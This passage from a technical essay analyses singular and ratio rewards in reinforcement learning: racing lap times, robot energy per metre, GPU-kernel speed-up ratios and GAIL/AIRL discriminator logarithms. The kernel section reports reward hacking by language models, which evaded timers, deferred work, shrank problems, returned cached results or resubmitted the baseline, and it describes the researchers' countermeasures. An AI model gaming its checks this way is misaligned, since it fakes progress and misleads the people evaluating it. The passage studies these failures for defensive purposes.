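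The elapsed time must include the time for putting the car back. Otherwise, the sprinter would have a ratio of 15/10 = 1.5, the highest of the three, and the method would correctly select it even though nobody wants that policy. In a simulator that resets instantly, the designer can add 100 steps to the elapsed time whenever the car leaves the track. At the correct time penalty of 0.7 per step, this subtracts 70 from the reward. If every policy completes the lap, E[P] is always 100, and any positive time penalty selects the policy with the shortest expected time.

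Researchers use the same method for other ratios. *Asynchronous Fractional Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Age-Minimal Mobile Edge Computing* (2024) minimises the average age of information by subtracting a multiple of the elapsed time from the penalty. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies the method to an investment's extra return per unit of risk, and proves that the successive ratios rise until they reach the best one.

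A single reward of progress / steps at the finish trains the car to maximise the expected ratio, which is different from maximising expected progress divided by expected time. Suppose one car always needs 150 steps to finish, while another needs 100 steps in half its runs and 250 in the other half, when it spins.

| Car | Expected ratio | Expected progress / expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.667 | 100/150 = 0.667 |
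| Erratic | (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 | 100/175 = 0.571 |

The erratic car has the higher expected ratio, but in 10,500 steps it completes about 60 laps while the steady car completes 70. For an endurance race, the ratio of the expectations is the better objective. The expected ratio gives extra weight to very fast laps, but it still averages over all laps, so it isn't quite right for a contest that counts only the best one.

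### Energy per metre at standstill

For walking robots, designers often care about the energy used per metre. Here the denominator is zero whenever the robot stands still, which may be how every episode begins. Suppose a robot uses 30 + 40v + 30v² watts at a speed of v metres per second, so that standing costs 30 watts. The energy per metre is then

30/v + 40 + 30v

| Speed (m/s) | Energy per metre (J) | With 0.1 added to the speed |
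|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 300 |
| 0.01 | 3,040 | 276 |
| 0.1 | 343 | 172 |
| 1 | 100 | 91 |
| 2 | 115 | 110 |

The most economical speed is 1 metre per second. Adding a guard of 0.1 to the denominator makes the penalty at rest finite but lowers the best speed to 0.84. If the program uses signed velocity, the guard only moves the singularity to −0.1 metres per second. At −0.15 the denominator is negative, so the penalty becomes a reward of about 730 for reversing. Using the absolute speed prevents this.

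A cap is another option. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Local Path Following* (2024) uses one for a similar zero in the reward of a student racing car. To discourage zigzagging, the formula adds a constant divided by the change in steering angle since the previous step, and limits the result to a maximum. Holding the wheel still makes the denominator zero, and there the cap works well because a steady wheel is the desired behaviour. (The printed formula multiplies by zero once the episode is over and applies the cap afterwards, so a steady wheel on the last step could give zero times infinity, which is NaN.)

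The cap would work poorly for the walking robot. If the penalty couldn't exceed 200, it would be the same for every speed below 0.19 metres per second, so a robot at rest would have no incentive to take a slow first step.

Dinkelbach's method again removes the division. The best energy per metre is 100 joules, so the designer gives the robot a credit of 100 for each metre and subtracts the energy it uses. The net cost per second is

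30 + 40v + 30v² − 100v = 30 × (1 − v)²

which is 30 at rest and zero at the most economical speed. The credit has to be about right, since the best speed is (credit − 40)/60. At 160 joules per metre, the robot should walk at 2 metres per second, and at 40 or less it should stand still.

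## Writing faster GPU programs: baseline time over measured time

In the racing reward, the elapsed time in the denominator is small only during the first few steps. When a language model writes programs for a graphics chip, the runtime in the denominator can be tiny at any point in training, either because a program really is fast or because the timer missed most of its work. The usual reward is still the speed-up ratio:

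baseline runtime / runtime of the new program

A kernel is a program that carries out an operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). Neural networks consist largely of such operations, so faster kernels make AI systems cheaper to train and run. Few programmers can write good kernels, and language models have few examples to learn from. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports that code for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, makes up less than 0.01 percent of The Stack, a large public collection of source code. Reinforcement learning gets around this shortage because it can train a model on its own scored attempts instead of expert examples.

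### How the training works

The model receives a program written in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and writes a GPU kernel that should compute the same result faster. A test program compiles the kernel and compares its outputs with the original's on random inputs. If they match, it times the kernel. A learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many of the tasks come from KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 PyTorch programs ranging from single operations to whole networks.

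The speed-up ratio is an obvious score for this. A computer can measure it without human judgement, and unlike a pass or fail it distinguishes a good kernel from a better one. As a ratio, it also puts short and long tasks on the same scale. Baronio and colleagues give a correct kernel

S = 0.3 + T_baseline / T_kernel

and an incorrect one 0. They chose this weighting after trying several. They also tried rewarding kernels that merely compile or run, but the model then wrote kernels that compiled and gave wrong results.

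The 0.3 for correctness makes safe kernels slightly more attractive. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 1.3, and a risky rewrite that triples the speed scores 3.3 if it works. The rewrite is the better choice if it works more than 39 percent of the time. Without the 0.3, it would only need to work 33 percent of the time.

The model, also called Kevin, gets several attempts at each task and receives the test results after each one. The reward for an attempt is its own score plus 0.4 times the next score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on, so a failed attempt still gets some reward if it leads to a fast kernel. On 100 new tasks, with 16 series of eight attempts each, Kevin solved 82 percent, compared with 56 percent for the model it started from. The mean speed-up of the best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10, counting unsolved tasks as zero.

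### One false timing against 500 honest ones

Suppose the baseline takes 1 millisecond. A kernel that takes 0.5 milliseconds has a speed-up ratio of 2. If a fault makes the timer read 0.001 milliseconds, the ratio is 1,000, as much as the total for 500 correctly timed kernels. If the timer reads zero, the ratio is infinite. With Kevin's way of sharing rewards between attempts, a false 1,000 on the fourth attempt also adds 400 to the third attempt's reward, 160 to the second's and 64 to the first's, even if the first attempt didn't compile.

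If a fault causes one timing in a thousand to read 0.001 milliseconds, the expected ratio of the 0.5-millisecond kernel rises from 2 to about 3.

Baronio and colleagues rescale the scores within each group of kernels written for the same task, so the learning algorithm never receives the raw score of 1,000. But with a false timing that large in the group, rescaling shrinks the differences between the correctly timed kernels. In a group of 16 with fourteen kernels at 2x, one at 1.5x and one falsely timed at 1,000x, the rescaled scores of the 2x and 1.5x kernels differ by 0.002. Without the false timing, they would differ by 4. The model learns almost nothing from that group except to write more kernels like the falsely timed one.

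### Measurement faults in CUDA-L1

This happened on a large scale early in the training described in *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which rewarded the plain ratio and timed kernels by KernelBench's method. In the first version, 82 of the 250 generated kernels (32.8 percent) did part of their work where the timer didn't record it. The overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold, although the exploit hadn't made the computation any faster. If the 18-fold figure is an average and the other 168 kernels averaged about 3-fold, the 82 must have averaged nearly 50-fold.

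Li and colleagues also found programs that delayed the computation until the timer had stopped, shrank the problem, or returned stored results from earlier runs. Some stored results passed the correctness test because it allows small numerical differences. Instructions in the prompt weren't enough to prevent the timing exploit, so Li and colleagues changed the test. The timer now waits for all of a kernel's work to finish, and the test confirms that the output exists before the timer stops. When the reward jumps, a second model inspects the code and compares it with the three most similar cases in a database of known exploits.

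Other checks deal with ordinary timing noise:

- Each test has a GPU to itself and runs the baseline and the new kernel in pairs, in random order, for 30 minutes.
- The program splits the measured ratios into seven buckets, averages each bucket and takes the median of the averages. It discards the result if the averages vary too much.
- If the speed-up is above 3, or more than twice the previous best, the program repeats the test on another GPU of the same type. It accepts the result only if the two differ by less than 10 percent.

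The second GPU catches one-off glitches, which Li and colleagues still see occasionally. It wouldn't catch a kernel that always evades the timer, because that kernel would score the same on both machines.

With the checks in place, the average speed-up was 3.12, the median 1.42 and the highest 120. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUDA Agent* that Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of speed-ups on new tasks. Still, a very large ratio can be genuine. In one task, the PyTorch program multiplied a full matrix by another that was zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The new kernel multiplied each row by one number and was 64 times as fast. A designer who discarded every ratio above 10 would lose genuine improvements like this one.

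### Four ways to limit the reward

Li and colleagues also limit the reward itself. They subtract the mean score μ, divide by the standard deviation σ and clip the result:

clip((ratio − μ)/σ, −1.5, 1.5)

The stated reason for the limit of 1.5 is that a 1.5-fold speed-up is already a significant improvement. But the clip applies after the division by σ, so the limit is in standard deviations and has no fixed relation to a 1.5-fold speed-up. It takes effect at 1.35x in a group with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and at 9x in a group with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4. The clip also doesn't protect the answers with valid timings, because the false timing has already inflated σ. Capping the ratio before computing μ and σ would avoid this.

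Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, use a logarithm, so that each doubling of speed is worth 1:

clip(log₂(ratio), −0.5, 4)

The upper limit corresponds to a speedup of 16x and the lower one to about 0.7x. The clip is meant to keep extreme outliers from dominating the reward. Mahmud and colleagues don't report training without it, so its contribution is unknown. The clip may well have affected many kernels, because one of their two tasks is to speed up ordinary sequential programs, and the trained model reaches a geometric mean speedup of 11x on one test set for that task.

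Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, train a model to write kernels for AMD's GPUs. A kernel earns 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for correct results, and for a ratio of at least 1 it also earns

min(0.375 × (log₂(ratio))², 1.5)

This term stops rising at a 4x speedup. In the paper's examples, kernels with speedups of 5.18x and 9.13x both have a total reward of 2.9, while one with a speedup of 2.17x has 1.87. The ratio must be required to be at least 1 because squaring removes the sign of the logarithm. Without that condition, a kernel four times slower than the baseline would receive the full 1.5.

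Liu and colleagues say that training is not very sensitive to this cap, and that the cap stabilises late training against noisy speed-ups above 15x. Their test is qualitative, with no scores for different caps. They explain that typical speed-ups during training stay well below the cap, which is consistent with the trained model's average speed-ups of 1.46x and 1.61x on two benchmarks. Yet four of their five worked examples exceed 4x. The cap may therefore have little effect on average but still remove the incentive to improve the kernels that could be sped up most.

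Dai and colleagues drop the continuous scale altogether. They compare a kernel with two baselines, PyTorch's ordinary "eager" mode and torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | −1 |
| Correct | 1 |
| More than 5 percent faster than eager mode | 2 |
| More than 5 percent faster than both | 3 |

"5 percent faster" here means that the kernel's runtime t is more than 5 percent below the baseline's runtime t₀, or (t₀ − t)/t₀ > 0.05.

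### Time saved

The quantity inside that threshold would also work as a reward on its own:

time saved = 1 − t/t₀

This reformulates the speed-up ratio by putting the measured runtime in the numerator and the baseline's runtime, which the new kernel normally can't affect, in the denominator. The reward is no longer singular at t = 0, and no speed-up can earn more than 1. The true 0.5-millisecond kernel gets 0.5, and the false timing gets 0.999.

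The ratio gives every slowdown a value between 0 and 1, but the time saved, as a fraction of the baseline time, has no lower limit. A kernel a hundred times slower than the baseline gets −99. The designer has to set a minimum reward for correct kernels and score incorrect ones below it. Otherwise, if incorrect kernels get 0, a correct kernel that takes twice as long as the baseline scores lower, at −1. Mahmud and colleagues' reward has a mild form of the same problem. A correct kernel at half the baseline's speed gets −0.5, while a kernel that fails one of five tests gets −0.4 (leaving out a separate term for the structure of the code).

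The next table scores five kernels under each rule. The eager baseline takes 1 millisecond, and torch.compile, used for the thresholds, takes 0.7 milliseconds. The rescaled column treats the five kernels as one group, and the squared logarithm is set to 0 for slowdowns.

| Measured time (ms) | Ratio | Rescaled, clipped at ±1.5 | Log₂, clipped | Squared log₂, capped | Thresholds | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
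| 2 | 0.5 | −0.507 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | −0.506 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.504 | 1 | 0.375 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −0.483 | 3.32 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 0.001 (false) | 1,000 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.999 |

The false timing scores 500 times as high as the 0.5-millisecond kernel under the plain ratio, 4 times as high under either logarithmic rule, and twice as high under time saved. In the rescaled column, the four kernels with real timings score almost the same.

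A bound limits the gain from a false measurement but does not detect it. In every column, the false timing has the highest score or ties for it. A bound is usually enough when false timings are rare accidents. One in a thousand raises the 0.5-millisecond kernel's expected score by 50 percent under the ratio, by 0.3 percent under the clipped logarithm and by 0.1 percent under time saved. A bound doesn't help much if the model can trigger the fault at will. A program that evades the timer then gets the maximum score on every task, while a correctly timed program gets it only where a large speed-up is possible, so evading the timer is still the optimal policy.

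Some faults occur without a small denominator. In Baronio and colleagues' early runs, a smaller model often handed in code that just called the original PyTorch program. The ratio is then about 1 and the score about 1.3, which no cap would reduce, while a real attempt that fails scores 0. Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model and gave a score of 0 to answers that used PyTorch's own operations.

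### Which kernels each rule favours

If every program always took the same time to run, any reward rule that always rises with speed would have the same optimal policy: write the fastest correct kernel. With a cap, kernels of different speeds can get the same reward. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the 64x kernel for the diagonal matrix gets no more reward than a 4x kernel, so a policy that stops at 4x is also optimal.

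In practice, one model learns all the tasks together, and the tasks that offer more reward influence it more. The table shows the gain from doubling a kernel's speed.

| Rule | 1x to 2x | 2x to 4x | 4x to 8x | 16x to 32x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Log₂, clipped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared log₂, capped | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholds | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time saved | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.03 |

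The ratio increases the reward most when a kernel already far ahead of its baseline gets faster still. Dai and colleagues criticise it for this, saying it is biased towards easy kernels. A reward based on time saved increases least for such kernels. That is reasonable if the kernel replaces a program that runs a fixed number of times, because going from a 16x to a 32x speedup then saves only 3 percent of the original time.

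The rules also differ in how much risk they encourage. Suppose the model can write a safe kernel with a 2x speedup, or attempt a rewrite that reaches 10x if correct and fails every test otherwise. Under Kevin's reward, the rewrite is worth trying if it works more than 22 percent of the time. Under the rewards of Liu and colleagues and of Mahmud and colleagues, it has to work about 55 percent of the time. Under the thresholds, it is never worth trying, because the safe kernel already gets the maximum reward of 3.

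Thresholds produced faster kernels than the plain ratio to torch.compile when Dai and colleagues trained the same system with each reward. The plain-ratio reward gave −1 for incorrect kernels. With the thresholds, 96.8 percent of the 250 KernelBench tasks ended with a kernel faster than torch.compile, and the geometric mean speed-up over it was 2.11. With the plain ratio, the figures were 60.4 percent and 1.25. The share of correct kernels was similar, at 98.8 and 96.8 percent.

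The reward that stops increasing beyond a 5 percent speed-up led to faster kernels overall. This may be partly because kernels improve in large steps. Merging several operations into one kernel can double the speed at once, and a model that has learned to do this on hard tasks gets the rest of the speed-up without being rewarded for it. The final score also uses the fastest kernel from a session of up to 200 turns, so the model doesn't have to stop at its best one.

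This is good evidence against the plain ratio in Dai and colleagues' system, but it may not carry over to the others. Their learning algorithm, PPO, doesn't rescale scores task by task, so a task with an easy tenfold gain counts much more than one where 10 percent is a good result. Kevin and CUDA-L1 rescale within each task, which removes part of that imbalance. The experiment also changed the number of baselines along with the reward formula, using one for the plain ratio and two for the thresholds. A clipped logarithm would have been a useful third condition, because it has a limit but still rewards progress beyond 5 percent.

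Thresholds are also unreliable for kernels close to the boundary. If a kernel really saves 4 percent and the timing error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, it passes the 5 percent test about 31 percent of the time. Whether it gets a reward of 2 or 3 then depends mostly on timing error. Dai and colleagues reduce this error by averaging repeated measurements. They also train only on tasks whose baseline takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds, which excludes programs so short that small timing errors would matter a lot.

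### Erratic kernels

Timing noise can also give a slower kernel a higher average ratio, even without a fault or an extreme value. Suppose one kernel always takes 0.5 milliseconds, while another takes 0.2 milliseconds on half its runs and 0.9 on the other half. The erratic kernel is slower on average, at 0.55 milliseconds. But with a baseline of 1 millisecond, its ratios are 5 and 1.11, which average 3.06, compared with 2 for the steady kernel.

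The mean of 1/t is always greater than 1 over the mean of t unless t is constant, because a fast run raises 1/t by more than an equally slow run lowers it. For small variations,

mean of 1/t ≈ (1 + v²) / (mean of t)

where v is the standard deviation of t divided by its mean. Variation of 10 percent inflates the average ratio by about 1 percent, and variation of 30 percent inflates it by about 9 percent or more. The logarithm has the same bias to a lesser degree. The table scores every run separately and then averages the scores.

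| Rule | Steady, 0.5 ms | Erratic, 0.2 or 0.9 ms | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 2 | 3.06 | erratic |
| Log₂, clipped | 1 | 1.24 | erratic |
| Squared log₂, capped | 0.375 | 0.75 | erratic |
| Time saved | 0.5 | 0.45 | steady |

Only time saved ranks the two kernels by their average runtime, because it is linear in t. The other three rules would do the same if the program averaged the times before applying them. Dividing the baseline by the average time, for example, gives the erratic kernel a ratio of 1/0.55 = 1.82, so the steady one scores higher. The expected ratio and the ratio of expectations differ in the same way for racing laps.

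Li and colleagues average the ratios, so their bucket averages contain this bias, and longer measurement doesn't remove it. Their test for variation between buckets wouldn't detect the erratic kernel either. With 3,000 independent runs in each bucket, the averages would have a variance of about 0.001, and the test discards a result only above 0.005. The size of the bias depends on how much real kernels vary. If a copy of the baseline program varied by 10 percent from run to run, independently of the baseline, its average ratio would be about 1.01, the threshold above which Li and colleagues count a speed-up. Pairing the runs helps, because a disturbance that slows both programs by the same factor cancels in the ratio.

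Mahmud and colleagues penalise erratic kernels. They time each kernel five times, compute the speed-up from the median and subtract 0.5 × v, where v measures how much the times vary. Using the median without the penalty wouldn't be enough. For the kernel that takes 0.2 or 0.9 milliseconds, the median of five runs is equally likely to be either value, so its expected score is still 1.24. The penalty lowers this to just over 0.9, slightly below the steady kernel's 1. With a weight of 0.25, the erratic kernel would still score higher.

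A preference for variation between attempts does less harm than a preference for variation in a single kernel's runtime, because a user can time several finished kernels and keep the fastest. Baronio and colleagues' mean speed-up of 1.10, for example, comes from the best of 16 series of attempts. If a kernel's runtime varies from run to run, choosing that kernel doesn't remove the variation.

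## Imitating an expert: the logarithm of a classifier's output

Some tasks, such as driving well, are easier to demonstrate than to score with a formula. Adversarial imitation learning turns recorded demonstrations into a reward by training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The reward is a logarithm of the classifier's output, so it has singular states even though nobody designed it for a particular task.

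*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method, known as GAIL. Training alternates between the classifier and the agent. The classifier receives state-action pairs, some from the expert's recordings and some from the agent's latest attempts, and learns to output D, the probability that a pair came from the expert. The agent then trains with a reward that rises with D. As the agent improves, the classifier has to find subtler differences, and ideally it ends up outputting D = 0.5 for every pair. On the larger simulated robots in Ho and Ermon's tests, the agents almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's score.

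### Three logarithms of the same probability

Ho and Ermon's reward is −log(1 − D), which they write as −log D because their D is the probability that a pair came from the agent. Another option is log D. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses log D − log(1 − D), called the AIRL reward after the paper's method.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | AIRL reward |
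|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | minus infinity | minus infinity |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 1 | infinity | 0 | infinity |

The best possible classifier gives these numbers a simple meaning. Suppose it trains on equally many pairs from both sides, and the expert visits a certain pair with density e and the agent with density a. The expert's share of those visits is

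D = e/(e + a)

so D/(1 − D) = e/a, and the AIRL reward is log(e/a), the log ratio of the two visit densities. It is positive where the expert goes more often than the agent and negative where the agent goes more often.

With the best classifier, D is 0 for pairs that the expert never visits. An untrained agent visits such pairs constantly, so log D and the AIRL reward would be minus infinity for much of early training. The reward −log(1 − D) is infinite where D is 1, but the agent would never collect it, because D is 1 only for pairs that the agent never visits. Real classifiers are neural networks that generalise from limited data, so their outputs are seldom exactly 0 or 1 before rounding, but they can get very close to either.

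### Ending the episode or carrying on

The sign of the reward matters more than its size when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Suppose an agent can end the episode now for a reward of 0 or continue for 100 steps, with gamma at 0.99 and the same D at every step. The table shows the return from continuing.

| D at every step | −log(1 − D) | log D | AIRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +6.7 | −146 | −139 |
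| 0.5 | +44 | −44 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +146 | −6.7 | +139 |

With −log(1 − D), the agent always gets more reward by continuing the episode, even if it behaves nothing like the expert, while with log D it always gets more by ending the episode, even if its imitation is nearly perfect. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias, and argues that a reward that can be positive or negative overcomes both.

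The AIRL reward can be positive or negative, but it still tends to encourage the agent to end the episode early. With the best classifier, the reward averaged over the agent's own steps is at most zero, and it is zero only when the agent takes each kind of step as often as the expert does. Suppose the expert divides its time equally between two kinds of step, while the agent spends 90 percent of its time on one of them. The agent gets log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 on most steps and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 on the rest, which averages −0.37 per step, so it gets more total reward by ending the episode than by continuing to practise.

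*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the agent. It also gives a small example of survival bias. The expert goes from position 1 to position 2 and then to the goal, while the agent goes back from position 2 to position 1 once before finishing. The best classifier for these two paths outputs 0.5 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes.

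With −log(1 − D) and gamma at 0.99, the direct route earns

0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

and the route with the loop earns 2.44. The step back pays nothing, but it lets the agent collect the 0.69 again. (Kostrikov and colleagues print 0.3 and 0.477 for the two rewards, which are base-10 logarithms. The base doesn't affect which route is better.) The direct route wins only if gamma is below about 0.73.

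An agent that imitated the expert perfectly would not keep doing so here. If it always took the direct route, D would be 0.5 on both steps and the return would be 1.38, but going back and forth forever would earn 34.8 from the same classifier.

### A reward without an expert

Kostrikov and colleagues measured how much of GAIL's success could come from survival bias. They fixed the classifier's output at 0.5 for every pair, so the agent got a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it did and received no information about the expert. They tested it on Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot's episode ends early if it falls. The agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly. Hopper's score includes 1 point for each step upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stays up without going anywhere would score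 about the same.

They also tried two tasks that a simulated Kuka robot arm should finish quickly. In one it had to reach a particular block, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations by controlling the arm in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D), the agent failed completely despite having 600 demonstrations.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) found survival bias in a much larger study, which trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five of the tasks, better behaviour tends to make episodes longer, because an episode ends when a robot falls or drops a pen. On those tasks −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives, unless the program also corrected for the bias. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) likewise reports that the positive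 logarithm works well on typical control tasks, while the supposedly unbiased reward works well only on specific kinds of task. Since many standard control tasks involve keeping a robot upright, such results are weak evidence about which reward is best for imitation in general.

### Rewarding the time after the end

The bias arises because an agent that ends the episode gets zero from then on. Zero is the worst possible reward under −log(1 − D) and the best possible one under log D. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore let the classifier score what comes after the end as well. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode finishes and never leaves. It has its own indicator, set to 1, and all its other features are 0. The classifier sees this state in both the expert's data and the agent's, and learns a reward r for it. Finishing then adds

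gamma × r/(1 − gamma)

to the last step's reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found that inserting this formula directly was much less stable than letting the agent learn the value of the absorbing state like that of any other state.

For the perfect imitator in the two-position example, D is 0.5 in the absorbing state too, so the agent gets 0.69 at every step after reaching the goal. The direct route is now worth 69.3 in total, compared with 34.8 for going back and forth. An agent that gives up too early spends more time in the absorbing state than the expert does, which lowers D there and makes giving up less attractive.

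With this change, Kostrikov and colleagues' agent quickly learned both Kuka tasks from the human demonstrations. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of −log(1 − D) on the five tasks disappeared. The AIRL reward then did best with recordings of trained agents, and −log(1 − D) with recordings of people.

A simpler remedy is to give every episode the same length, so that a positive or negative offset adds the same amount to every return. The open-source library `imitation` raises an error by default if episodes differ in length, and its documentation has a warning page titled "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". But Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) found in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that fixed lengths significantly reduced performance on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

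The three rewards can also rank paths of equal length differently. Suppose one path has a step with D = 0.98 and a step with D = 0.02, while another has two steps with D = 0.5. Under −log(1 − D), the uneven path has the higher total, 3.93 to 1.39. Under log D it has the lower total, −3.93 to −1.39, and under the AIRL reward both paths total zero.

### Rounding D to 1

A classifier's neural network doesn't produce D directly. It produces a raw output x, which can be any number, and the program converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function:

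D = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

At x = 17, D differs from 1 by 0.00000004. Float32 numbers just below 1 are 0.00000006 apart, so at about this point D rounds to exactly 1 and −log(1 − D) becomes −log(0). This error, called catastrophic cancellation, occurs because the program rounds D before subtracting it from 1.

An epsilon guard makes the result finite. With −log(1 − D + 0.00000001), the reward can't exceed −log(0.00000001) = 18.4. The table assumes that the program stores the float32 number closest to the true D.

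| Raw output x | Correct −log(1 − D) | Float32, no guard | Float32 with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 15 | 15.00 | 15.03 | 14.99 |
| 16 | 16.00 | 15.94 | 15.86 |
| 17 | 17.00 | 16.64 | 16.48 |
| 18 | 18.00 | infinite | 18.42 |
| 30 | 30.00 | infinite | 18.42 |

The guarded reward jumps by almost 2 between x = 17 and x = 18 and is constant from there on. The program also has to add the guard after subtracting D from 1. If it computes 1 + 0.00000001 first, float32 rounds the sum to 1 and the guard has no effect. Limiting D to at most 0.99999999 also fails, because float32 rounds that limit to 1.

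The choice of label also affects numerical accuracy. If D is the probability that a pair came from the agent, as in Ho and Ermon's paper, the same reward is −log D, which becomes large when D is close to 0 instead of 1. Float32 can represent very small numbers, so this version stays accurate until x is about 88.

A guard can also change the optimal policy. Suppose the agent in the two-position example goes back and forth forever. It never takes the step to the goal, so the best classifier gives that step D = 1. Without a guard, the reward for finishing is infinite, so the agent would do better to leave the loop. With the guard, the reward for finishing is 18.4, while staying in the loop is worth 34.5 from position 2. Going back and forth is therefore optimal, and retraining the classifier doesn't help, because the step to the goal already gets the highest reward the guard allows.

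### Using the raw output instead

Some algebra removes the subtraction. Since 1 − D = 1/(1 + e^x) and D/(1 − D) = e^x,

- −log(1 − D) = log(1 + e^x)
- log D = −log(1 + e^(−x))
- log D − log(1 − D) = x

This reformulation gives exactly the same rewards in exact arithmetic, so it keeps the same optimal policy, and no guard is needed. The AIRL reward is just the network's raw output. For the other two, the program still has to avoid computing e^x for large x, because e^89 is too large for float32. A safe version of log(1 + e^x) is

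max(x, 0) + log(1 + e^(−|x|))

in which the exponential is never above 1. An accurate routine for ln(1 + x), like the one in Goldberg's interest example, handles the remaining logarithm.

Published libraries already work this way. The GAIL code in the imitation library passes the raw output to PyTorch's built-in log-sigmoid function, with no added constant, and Tianshou, another reinforcement-learning library, does the same. On GitHub, a user of an older, popular GAIL implementation asked why one line applies a sigmoid and the next line inverts it. The two lines cancel in exact arithmetic, but in float32 they give infinity once D has rounded to 1. Deleting both lines would give the correct reward.

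Fu and colleagues' classifier contains a second quantity that can approach zero. They define

D = e^f/(e^f + π)

where f is a learned function and π is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the action it took. The AIRL reward is then f − log π. An action with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the reward, but the agent takes it only once in a thousand steps, so it adds just 0.007 on average. imitation computes f − log π directly for the classifier, without taking a logarithm of D, and gives the agent only f as its reward. Orsini and colleagues found that including log π in the classifier significantly hurt performance.

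### Large rewards that remain

Computing the reward correctly doesn't limit its size. If the classifier separates the agent from the expert with a raw output of −30, the AIRL reward is −30 per step, and 100 such steps give a discounted return of about −1,900 with gamma at 0.99. Before the reformulation, a guard would have capped −log(1 − D) at 18.4, but now only the classifier limits the reward. Kostrikov and colleagues constrain their classifier with a gradient penalty, which discourages overly steep changes in its output between similar inputs.

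Orsini and colleagues also tested clipping the rewards. Clipping brought small gains for −log(1 − D) and didn't help log D or the AIRL reward. It helped significantly with a fourth reward, FAIRL (−x × e^x). The table compares FAIRL with two of the logarithmic rewards and with a bounded formula that Chirra and colleagues found in 2025.

| Raw output x | −log(1 − D) | AIRL | FAIRL | Chirra and colleagues |
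|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | −2 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 2 | −14.8 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | −9.7 billion | 1.00 |

At x = 20 the logarithmic rewards are large but manageable, while the FAIRL reward is enormous. This fits Orsini and colleagues' results and suggests that the logarithm of a well-regularised classifier's output rarely needs a further limit.

Chirra and colleagues still used all three logarithmic rewards as baselines, written in terms of the raw output. On MinAtar, log D and the AIRL reward did poorly. They attribute this to the rewards being mostly negative, which encourages agents to end the game early. On simulated robots with fixed episodes of 1,000 steps, which agents can't end early, the AIRL reward did slightly better than −log(1 − D).

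To find their own formula, they had a language model combine and modify existing rewards, trained agents with 200 candidates on one MinAtar game, and kept those whose agents came closest to the expert. The winner was

0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

which always lies between 0 and 1. On the game used for the search, it improved the score by 12.5 percent over −log(1 − D). It also did significantly better on the other MinAtar games. The advantage depends on the classifier, though. Chirra and colleagues tried five ways of regularising it, including none, and the new reward won in three. With no regularisation, −log(1 − D) scored 0.85 and the new reward 0.80, on a scale where the expert scores 1.

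They suggest that the bounds make training more stable. But they also tested sigmoid(x) and 0.5 × (tanh(x) + 1) separately, and both did worse despite having the same bounds. Their other explanation, that the new reward is close to zero for behaviour that looks random, seems more likely. In the choice between stopping and continuing for 100 steps, an agent with x = −2 throughout would earn 8.0 by continuing under −log(1 − D), but only 0.14 under the new formula. The new reward is never negative, so it still favours longer episodes, but an agent gains very little from surviving without imitating the expert.

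## Scoring reasoning by the log-probability of the right answer

Language models can learn to reason by trial and error. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, and gets a reward if a program finds the answer correct. For many questions no such program exists, because a correct proof or explanation can take many forms. The training data may still contain one good answer to each question, called the reference answer. The training software can then replace the model's answer with the reference answer and use the probability that the model gives it, following the model's reasoning, as the reward. Reasoning that points towards the reference answer makes that answer more probable.

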